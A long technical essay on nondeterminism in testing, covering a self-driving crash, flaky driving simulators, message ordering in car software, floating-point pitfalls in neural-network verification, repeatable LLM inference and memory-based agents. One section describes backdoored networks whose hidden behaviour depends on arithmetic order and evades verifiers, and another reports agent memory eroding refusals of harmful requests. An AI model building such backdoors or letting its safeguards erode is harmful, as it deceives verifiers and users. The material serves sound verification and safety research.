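A suitable test would use a sequence of recorded positions of someone crossing a road. Testers could choose a label for each position and check whether the predicted path enters the car's lane. They could also run the sequence twice, once with a constant label and once with changing labels. The estimated speed should be about the same both times because the positions are the same. The second test is convenient because testers don't need to know the correct path.

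Four classes allow only 12 possible changes from one class to another, so testers can easily try them all. But a single change leaves the software without a speed estimate only briefly, and the danger in Tempe came from repeated changes. Ten updates allow more than a million sequences of classes, so testers could start with those most likely to cause trouble, such as a change of class at every update.

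Two years before the crash, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) recommended fault injection as an efficient way to test unusual situations. Testers using this method deliberately introduce errors, such as false labels.

More driving was a less reliable way to find the problem. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. But the problem appears only if the software keeps changing its label for the person, the person's path crosses the car's, and the operator doesn't take over first.

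After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in each car. When Uber ran newer software on data from the crash, the system began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is weak evidence that keeping earlier positions helps, because the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation hardly tested what it does when an object's class keeps changing.

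### When the same test gives different results

Recorded data are enough to test a tracker but not a whole car. If new software brakes earlier than the old version, the recorded images no longer match what the car's cameras would see. Engineers therefore use simulators that compute new images and positions as the car moves.

In slides on the same subject as their 2016 paper, Koopman and Wagner warned that non-deterministic algorithms make tests impossible to repeat. They listed this among the problems with developing fully autonomous cars using the V model, the usual scheme in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. A later blog post, *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), gives randomised path planning as an example and raises the question of how to tell whether a car passed a test by luck.

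Their concern was the driving software. Researchers have since found that simulators vary between runs as well.

### A thousand runs of the same junction

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues tested CARLA, a widely used driving simulator built on a video-game engine, in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). Game engines are designed for speed and smooth graphics, and players don't mind if the same moves lead to slightly different results.

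The researchers gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction, with no driving software involved. They ran each of six scenarios 1,000 times and recorded every position at intervals of a tenth of a second. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to vary the load on the computer's processors. They measured variation as the standard deviation of a car's or pedestrian's position across runs, at the moment when it was largest. They set a limit of 1 centimetre, because a much larger variation could turn a near miss into a collision.

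| Scenario | Largest variation, all runs | Largest variation below 75% load and before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost none |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost none | Almost none |

Collisions had a delayed effect on other traffic. In the pedestrian scenario, the behaviour of a second car not involved in the collision began to vary between runs about five seconds later.

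Large variations can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, someone who made only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no large variation and might conclude that the simulator was deterministic.

The researchers had already used a fixed time step for the physics and made the simulator wait for outside programs, but the variation remained. They recommend both measures, along with fixed random seeds and a single version of the software. The engine's "enhanced determinism" setting made no significant difference, and tying the simulator to one processor core reduced the variation by only 2%. Giving the simulator priority over other programs helped more. This suggests that task scheduling is an important cause, although the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

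Their main advice is to keep the load below 75% and ignore everything after a collision. Ignoring what follows a collision is acceptable when testing whether a car crashes, but it rules out studying what happens next, such as whether a second car stops in time. The 75% figure comes from one computer, so other teams have to measure their own limit.

### Tests that pass and fail

A few centimetres matter only if they change the result of a test. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often test results change between runs. They combined two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with four driving systems in five set-ups. For most set-ups, they generated 1,000 random tests and ran each one ten times. They generated only 100 tests for Transfuser, the slowest. The table gives the share of flaky tests, which are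 tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

| Set-up | Stay in lane | Avoid other vehicles | Avoid fixed objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, simple controller | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1% | – | – | – |

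The simulator alone does not explain these differences, since the three CARLA set-ups gave very different results. The two BeamNG set-ups used the same driver as well as the same simulator, but 67% of lane-keeping tests were flaky in one and only 1% in the other, where the tests had no other vehicles or weather. However, they measured lane-keeping slightly differently.

Discarding inconsistent tests is one response, but it would hide real failures, because a driving system that hits another car in only some runs of the same situation is still unsafe. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished beneath the car. In 11, a car became unstable, for example by spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

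Running each test several times exposes more failures. With Pylot, ten runs of each test exposed 66 cases of driving too close to another vehicle, while single runs exposed 19. For the simple controller, the paper reports 645 such failures with ten runs and none with one, which is hard to believe. If 645 tests each failed at least once in ten runs, single runs should have produced about 65 failures.

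Running a test ten times also takes ten times as long, so Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from one run whether a test is flaky. Testers then need to repeat only the tests it flags. Its F1-scores, which penalise both missed flaky tests and false alarms, were between 82% and 96%.

### Simulation practice since 2025

Some simulators are more repeatable than others. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of its benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA but none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. Switching simulators may therefore be the simplest remedy if the alternative can represent the same scenes.

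A deterministic simulator cannot make the software under test repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a lift-control system that runs in a deterministic simulator but uses a randomised search to assign lifts. This randomness complicates delta debugging, which shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and rerunning what is left. Normally, if the shorter test passes, the removed part was necessary for the failure, but when a test fails only some of the time, the shorter version may have passed by chance.

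*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that researchers have proposed very few remedies for flaky tests other than discarding them. One alternative is to run each test in two simulators and give more weight to results on which they agree. This is a sensible way to decide which failures to investigate first, but disagreements also deserve attention because they may reveal situations in which the car only just avoids a crash.

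Other researchers accept the variation and measure it. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical simulation 30 times before comparing models of a vehicle's motion. The results varied even without simulated sensor noise, so the study ran every model 30 times as well. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), a comparison of driving systems, notes that CARLA's results differ even with a fixed seed for the traffic. It treats each run as one sample and gives a range of uncertainty with its scores.

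Averages over many runs show how often a car fails, but they don't help an engineer reproduce a particular failure. To do that, the engineer has to remove the cause of the variation. According to the 2026 study of vehicle models, the variation comes from a non-deterministic solver in the car's controller and from programs that exchange messages without a fixed order.

### Putting messages in order

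The order of messages can change the result even in very small programs. Suppose one program asks another to set a counter to 1, add 2 and report the total. If the second program handles each request in a separate task, the requests may take effect in any order, and the reported total may be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, show a similar program that gives four different answers. Their program follows the Adaptive Platform, a standard for advanced car software from the carmakers' partnership AUTOSAR.

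They then studied AUTOSAR's demonstration of a brake assistant, a chain of five programs. The first captures a camera image about every 50 milliseconds, the second passes it on, the third finds the lane, the fourth looks for vehicles in that lane, and the fifth decides whether to brake. Each program after the first keeps only the latest message from the one before it, and reads that message when its own 50-millisecond timer goes off.

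Whether this works depends on how the timers line up. If a program reads 25 milliseconds after the previous one writes, small delays do no harm. If it reads only one millisecond after, a two-millisecond delay leaves it with nothing new to read. The next image may then overwrite the late one before the program reads it. The program that looks for vehicles can also combine one image with the lane detected in another.

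The researchers ran the same brake assistant code 20 times and counted lost and mismatched data. The error rate averaged 5.60% but ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%. At 20 images a second, that is anywhere from one error every four or five minutes to more than four a second. The rate seemed to depend mainly on when each program happened to start, so a tester who started the system only once could have seen almost no errors or several every second.

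The team's solution was to put a time tag on every message and have each program handle messages in the order of their tags. A program must therefore wait until no message with an earlier tag can still arrive. If a message has the tag t, the receiver handles it at

t + D + L + E

where D is the time allowed for the sender to finish its work, L is the longest time a message can take to arrive and E is the largest difference between the two computers' clocks. For example, if the lane-finding program has 25 milliseconds for its work and a message takes at most 5, the next program handles a message with the tag 100 at 130 milliseconds. In this test the programs shared a clock, so E was zero.

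With these changes, the errors disappeared. The programs' own calculations stayed almost the same, because the team changed mainly how they communicate.

The main drawback is delay, because every step takes as long as its worst case. With the team's settings, a decision to brake comes 75 milliseconds after an image reaches the second program. A car at 45 miles per hour travels about 1.5 metres in that time. In the original version, data also waited up to 50 milliseconds at each timer, so the new version is not necessarily slower overall.

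The method also depends on correct time limits, which the team only estimated. Finding the true worst case would take the kind of timing analysis that aviation requires. Designers can choose shorter limits to reduce the delay, but some messages will then arrive too late. The new version is still an improvement because its software can detect a late message and respond to it, while the original brake assistant lost images without any sign of an error.

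Camera images still reach the car's computer at slightly irregular times. The second program in the chain tags each image with its arrival time, so an exact replay needs both the images and the tags. With these, engineers can repeat a failure as often as they like, provided each program always computes the same output from the same input.

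## Neural networks and the order of arithmetic

A neural network with fixed weights can give different outputs for the same input. Mathematically, the network is one long formula made of multiplications, additions and simple steps such as replacing a negative number with zero. Computers round the result of almost every step, so the output can depend on the order in which they add the numbers.

### Why the order matters

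Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that fit this format are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Each neuron in a large network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a parallel processor may split that work between its cores. Suppose the products are 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, which add up to 2. A single core adding from left to right rounds away the first 1 and gets 1. If two cores each add half of the list, each rounds away its 1, and the total is 0. Even ten numbers can be added, two at a time, in more than 34 million ways.

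Rounding errors are usually much smaller than this. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound that holds for any order. If a neuron adds n products, then apart from a tiny allowance for products close to zero, its rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × S

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and S is the sum of the products' sizes, ignoring their signs. With 1,000 products, the error is at most about 0.006% of S. This is harmless if the total is about as large as S. But if large positive and negative products cancel, as in the example, the error can be larger than the total.

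### Proving a property for a whole region

A network verifier tries to prove that every input in a region gives an acceptable output. Testing can't do this because there are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, so even two inputs in that range have about a billion billion combinations.

The simplest method works with intervals. Take a network with two inputs, x between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

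a = max(0, x + y)

b = max(0, x − y)

The output, 2a − b + 1, must never be negative. The verifier finds the smallest and largest value of each neuron, then combines these bounds.

| Values of x | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 7 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 7 |

The first row neither proves nor disproves the requirement. The output could be −1 only if a were 0 and b were 2, but a is 0 only when x is 0, and b is 2 only when x is 2. The intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. When the verifier splits the region in half, as in the other two rows, it can prove the requirement for each half and so for the whole region.

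Verifiers can repeat this splitting as often as needed, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The best tools therefore also use tighter bounds than intervals. For example, they may bound each neuron by linear formulas in x and y, which capture some of the connections between neurons.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

For years the standard test case for verifiers was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its roughly two-gigabyte look-up table. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, which give the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One property to prove is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and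 approaching. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved such properties with a solver called Reluplex, although some proofs took hours.

ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks in the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 25 sets of problems. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and accepts many kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind language models.

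Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the best tools can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, but that networks with more than a few million are still difficult to verify. Methods can handle larger networks if they only bound how quickly a network's output can change. According to Murray, recent work has applied such methods to billion-parameter models.

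Verification is limited by what engineers can specify as well as by the network's size. They can write down what ACAS Xu must not advise, but nobody has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". For images, verifiers usually prove robustness, which means that no small change to a given image alters the network's label, whether or not that label is correct.

### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

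Most of these proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show how computed results can differ, using the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks apply to a neuron's output. In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 takes the second number past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and the computer rounds the denominator up.

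Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found cases in which rounding made two verifiers give wrong results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on where they run.

They started with an ordinary network that recognises handwritten digits and added a few "detector" neurons. Each detector adds constants whose total depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, like the sums at the start of this section. They connected the detectors to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a network. The network works normally in most settings but gives wrong labels when the detectors' totals change.

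The normal network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly, compared with 0.11% when the backdoor was active. Szász and colleagues tested three order-dependent networks with two software libraries, on ordinary and graphics processors, with images processed singly or ten at a time. On the same graphics processor, one network failed when it received one image at a time but worked normally with ten.

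They then ran eight verifiers on the networks, in ten set-ups, and counted a success only if the verifier certified none of 100 images.

| Backdoor | Set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|
| Depends on 32-bit or 64-bit precision | 0 of 10 |
| Depends on order, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Depends on order, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
| Depends on order, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

The hardest backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, although some permissible orders would trigger it.

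The verifiers missed backdoors because each followed its own order of additions. The 32-bit sum 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 shows why order matters. Adding from left to right is exact at every step, so interval arithmetic gives 16,777,218 as both the lower and upper bound. If the deployed program starts with 16,777,216, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 16,777,216, which is outside the bounds. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would only calculate the mathematical formula more accurately.

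These networks show that such a proof can fail, but they don't show that it often does, because an attacker has to design the weights. Murray's experiments give a better idea of the risk for ordinary networks. He searched three normally trained image classifiers for pairs of images that a formally verified certifier had wrongly declared safe, and found none at the usual distances. False certificates did exist at distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

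Murray got a different result after altering the weights to add a large constant to every neuron in one layer and cancel it in the next, which mathematically makes almost no difference. The altered digit classifier still classified 98.33% of its test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those it approved. For a classifier of everyday objects, he found counterexamples to 7.9% of the certificates.

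### Allowing for rounding in the proof

One remedy is for the verifier to copy the deployed program's arithmetic exactly. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are reliable if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme total. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method exists. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which makes it possible to limit the rounding error.

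Murray instead adds an allowance for rounding. His certifier starts with the margin m, the gap between the scores of the network's chosen label and a rival. It also uses a number L, the most that the gap can change for each unit of change in the input. The usual check approves an image for changes up to size ε if m > L × ε. Murray's check is

m > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ covers rounding for the original image and E₂ covers rounding for any image within distance ε. If m is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the usual check passes because 2 is more than 1.5. Murray's check also passes if the two allowances add up to 0.1, but fails if they add up to 0.6.

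This check rejected every false certificate in his experiments. It reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of the six models. On the sixth, the classifier of everyday objects, the share fell from 46% to 19%. Measuring the actual rounding error with a 64-bit copy of the network raised the share to 33%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no inputs.

Murray's error bound covers every order of additions, but the computer-checked version of his proof covers only one fixed order. The certifier is also an unverified Python program. Both gaps are much smaller than the one left by ignoring rounding, and the method is probably worthwhile for a network of this size.

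Engineers could avoid the problem by verifying the network's actual code, but the tools aren't ready. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% and wrong ones on 3%.

### Language models at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it normally uses these probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same answer to the same question every time, but in practice the answers often differ.

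In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejected the common explanation that outputs vary because a parallel processor's cores may finish in a different order each time. The company pointed out that a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The calculations that a language model needs to produce text can all be repeatable in this way.

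The number of requests that the server handles together, called the batch size, varies. With a large batch, the software can give each core all the additions for one request. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each request's additions between several cores. Splitting them changes the order of the additions, which can change the result, as in the four-number example above, which gives 1 with one core and 0 with two. A busier server can therefore give a different answer to the same question.

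The answers look non-deterministic because the user does not see one of the inputs, the other requests in the batch. The robot planner's route likewise depended on an unseen input, processor load.

The tiny rounding differences can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable, and the model then continues from different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

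The lab solved the problem by making every sum independent of the batch size. For most operations, it divided the work the same way whatever the batch size. Sums over a long text need to run on several cores, so the lab fixed the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. For example, it always divided 1,000 numbers into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

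In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it. The lab had not yet tried hard to make its version fast.

### How available the fix is

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer such a mode. As of late November 2026, vLLM's guide, *Batch Invariance*, still describes vLLM's mode as a beta. It works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors and with a list of tested models. An earlier version of the guide said it required recent NVIDIA chips. If the user also fixes the random seed, answers are repeatable at temperatures above zero.

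Users should still test the mode on their own models and hardware. Yang, In and Zhang (*Batch-invariance*, 2025) tested the first version of vLLM's fix on small models, and every model's results still depended on the batch.

The main obstacle to deterministic inference has been its speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example in which a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

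Newer methods are faster. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the built-in modes, which use one cautious method for each operation, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Detent keeps many of the fast methods but fixes the choice between them before the server starts, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the batch shape constant, which adds between 5.4% and 6.9% to the running time in vLLM. Both are research systems from November 2026, but they weaken the argument that repeatable answers are too slow for everyday use.

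Customers of a hosted service depend on its provider for reproducible output. In *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI promised only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when the user supplied the same seed. Microsoft warned in *reproducible output* that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported system version both matched.

These fixes also apply only to one set-up. Xin and colleagues promise identical results only if the model, settings and hardware arrangement stay the same. To keep a frozen model exactly as tested, as aviation rules may require, an engineer therefore has to freeze the software and hardware that run it as well as its weights.

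### Repeatable but wrong

A repeatable model is easier to debug, but its answers are not necessarily better. The Feynman answers first differed in using "Queens, New York" or "New York City", which are both correct.

Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. With SGLang's standard settings, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. With its deterministic mode, the wording never changed, so the model got the same 84 problems wrong every time, for an accuracy of 93.6%.

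A tester who asked each question twice and compared the answers would have found no fault with any of those 84. Under the standard settings, the answers to 33 problems differed between runs, so at least one answer to each had to be wrong. Testers who use a repeatable mode can look for similar disagreements by rewording the question or changing the seed, and can then reproduce any they find.

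## Language-model agents with lasting memory

An agent built on a language model can act differently from one week to the next, even if every call to the model is repeatable, because the agent keeps notes. These notes change as the agent runs, like a self-driving car's list of tracked objects, but they can last for months and affect tasks that have little to do with the ones that produced them.

### The loop and the store

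An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and any relevant notes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a calendar search, or with a final answer.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model gives a final answer.
5. The program saves a note about the task in a store, which is a file or database outside the model.

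To find relevant notes, the program often uses a second, smaller model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program retrieves the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the request.

The model's weights stay fixed, so the model is "learned" AI by the FAA's definitions. But the agent as a whole keeps changing in service, as "learning" AI does.

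### One request, two actions

Suppose an office agent retrieves only the note in its memory store that is most similar to the request. A tester gives it the request "Book the design team's usual room for Thursday at 10" twice, with the same weights, random seed, date and calendar. Rooms A and B are both free. One run uses a copy of the store from Monday and the other a copy from Friday. The similarity scores are invented.

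| | Monday's store | Friday's store |
|---|---|---|
| "The design team meets in Room A" | Similarity 0.79 | Similarity 0.79 |
| "Booked Room B for the design team's Thursday meeting" | Not yet written | Similarity 0.88 |
| Action | Books Room A | Books Room B |

On Wednesday the projector in Room A was broken, so a user asked for Room B for that week only. The agent's note left out the reason. When the agent mistakenly books Room B again, it saves another note like the first, which makes the same mistake more likely next time.

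Whether this counts as non-determinism depends on what the tester records, as with the robot that kept its search tree between drives. If the recording includes the memory store, the agent does the same thing every time.

### Testing an agent with a history

Testing such an agent means testing the model, the tools and the stored history together. If the tester starts with an empty memory, the result applies mainly to the agent's first task. Even if each task could leave only one of two notes, the memory could hold any of 2^99 (more than 6 × 10^29) combinations of notes by the start of the hundredth task.

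Tests of recall alone are not enough to verify an agent with lasting memory. *MemoryArena* (2026) reports that memory systems score almost perfectly on existing recall tests, but that it is unclear whether this helps agents act correctly. Its own tasks span several sessions, and an agent lacks some of the information it needs in later sessions unless it has kept track of the earlier ones.

Testers also need to check that a test depends on the history. *DolphinBench* (2026) does this by running each proposed task four times. The agent must succeed in both runs that include the relevant past messages and fail in both runs without them. This rules out tasks that an agent could complete by guessing, but it also rules out tasks that the agent would do correctly if a bad note didn't mislead it. Testers have to look for those separately, by comparing the agent's results with and without its notes.

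### How accumulated notes change behaviour

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how a growing memory affected three agents. One answered questions about health records, one predicted a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records of past tasks in memory, then worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 new tasks. They ran each agent under four policies for adding records. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

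| Records added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only those that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. If it was wrong and the agent saved its own result, the agent could pass the error on to later tasks. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the outputs in the driving agent's retrieved records with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent saved everything, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as it completed more tasks. A test that ended after a few tasks would have missed most of this effect.

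The last row of the table is an upper limit, because the researchers compared each result with a known answer, which a working agent rarely has. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, although larger models tended to copy too.

Deleting records helps only if the program can identify the bad ones. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged results against the correct answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

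Many agents store general rules inferred from past tasks, either alongside records of those tasks or in place of them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared these designs over ten rounds of tasks. After each round they froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on tasks it had not seen. Averaged over three models and three sets of tasks, agents that kept only records succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that kept only rules and 49.3% for those that kept both. Agents with the best design succeeded 59.9% of the time. They kept the records, worked out new guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and then discarded it.

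The benefit of discarding guidance varied a lot between models. On simulated household tasks, it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 92.7% to 96.0%.

The researchers suggest that a faulty rule can return after someone deletes it. While the rule is stored, the agent follows it and saves records of doing so, and it may later infer the same rule from those records. The evidence is a statistical association between old and new rules, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles the Spirit rover's restart loop, in which the computer kept recreating the fault from stored data.

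Notes can also weaken an agent's safety training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it accumulated strategies from earlier tasks. With the strategies, its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A safety test run only with an empty memory would not have detected this change.

### Wrong, stale and conflicting notes

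A wrong note was never true, while a stale note was true once. Two notes conflict if they cannot both be true now.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how four small models handle such notes in 300 scenarios, including room bookings like the one above. In half of them, the stored note was the only source for the answer. When that note was stale, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. This is hardly a fault in the models, since nothing available to them showed that anything had changed.

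In the other half, the model's input also included the correct, current information. The three larger models then ignored a plain stale note. But when the researchers made the stale note look newer than the current information, the largest model followed it in up to 100% of cases. A one-day difference produced most of the effect. A program could cause this by accident, for example by rewriting an old note and stamping it with today's date.

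When the store held both the old and the new value and no other source was available, the two smallest models chose the old value half the time, and the two largest almost never did. All four performed almost perfectly when a program resolved the conflict before the model saw the notes. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better, but resolving conflicts in ordinary code seems sensible for any model.

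In *StaleBench* (2026), retrieval by similarity returned the outdated version of a fact 53% of the time. Both versions name the same person or thing, so they match the question about equally well, and which one is retrieved is close to random. If the model receives only one version, it can't compare the two.

Some changes leave no conflict in the store. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) studies cases in which someone alters an application's database without notifying the agent. The agent's note still matches the request and nothing in the store contradicts it, so the agent has to check the database before acting.

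Testing what an agent does is more reliable than asking it whether a memory is out of date. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 conflict scenarios, found that a model may recognise an outdated memory and still not apply the new information. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes the typical result as a "confidently wrong action", such as sending a parcel to a customer's old address.

### Snapshots, replay and version records

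To investigate a wrong action, engineers need to know what was in the agent's memory store at the time. What they can do depends on which records they have.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of the store | Start a new run with the same notes |
| Log of every model output and tool result | Step through the old run without calling the model |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and retrieval program | Run the same agent again |
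| History of each note | Find the task that produced a bad note |

Replaying a log reproduces the old run exactly, even if the model's provider has since withdrawn the model. But it cannot show what a corrected agent would have done, because the log has no result for a tool call that the old version never made. Recorded camera images have the same limitation when a new version of a car's software brakes earlier than the old one did. Engineers then need a simulated copy of the tools that starts with the same data as the old run. A snapshot of only the agent's notes would not capture changes in the outside database.

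A log can also serve as a test oracle. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents worked with files that could be locked or unlocked. A simple program could replay the history of events and work out which files were locked at any moment, so the paper could count an agent's violations without relying on the agent's own account. It also ran some comparisons from saved histories, because agents that run freely end up in different states.

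Testers could take snapshots of a working agent after ten, a hundred and a thousand tasks and run the same tests on each. They should let the agent read the store but not write to it, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou did. Otherwise the first test may change the result of the second.

### Success every time

Agents also behave differently between runs that start with the same memory store, because sampling is random and load on a server can change the arithmetic. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs of the same task. Several sequences may be acceptable, so a good oracle checks the result rather than the sequence. For example, τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, checks the database's final state and what the agent told the customer, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026).

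The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces it to τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. An older measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight of eight runs and a 99.999999% chance of succeeding in at least one. The second figure is useful if a person or a program can pick out the good result. The first matters more for an agent that sends payments.

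Testers have to repeat each task to estimate pass^k for a whole benchmark, because agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of completing each of ten tasks, while another always completes nine of them and always fails the tenth. Both average 90%, but the first agent's pass^8, the average chance that it completes a task in all eight runs, is 43%, while the second's is 90%.

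*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage analysis tasks and counts an agent as consistent on a task only if every decision is right in all three attempts. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 26 but every time on only 15. A small gap between these two scores can mean that an agent reliably fails. On another group of 18 tasks, the same model never succeeded, so the gap was zero.

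These measures are meaningful only if the runs are comparable. If an agent saves notes after each run, the eighth run starts with notes from the previous seven. Testers can restore the same memory snapshot before every run, but pass^k then measures the agent's performance only with that memory.

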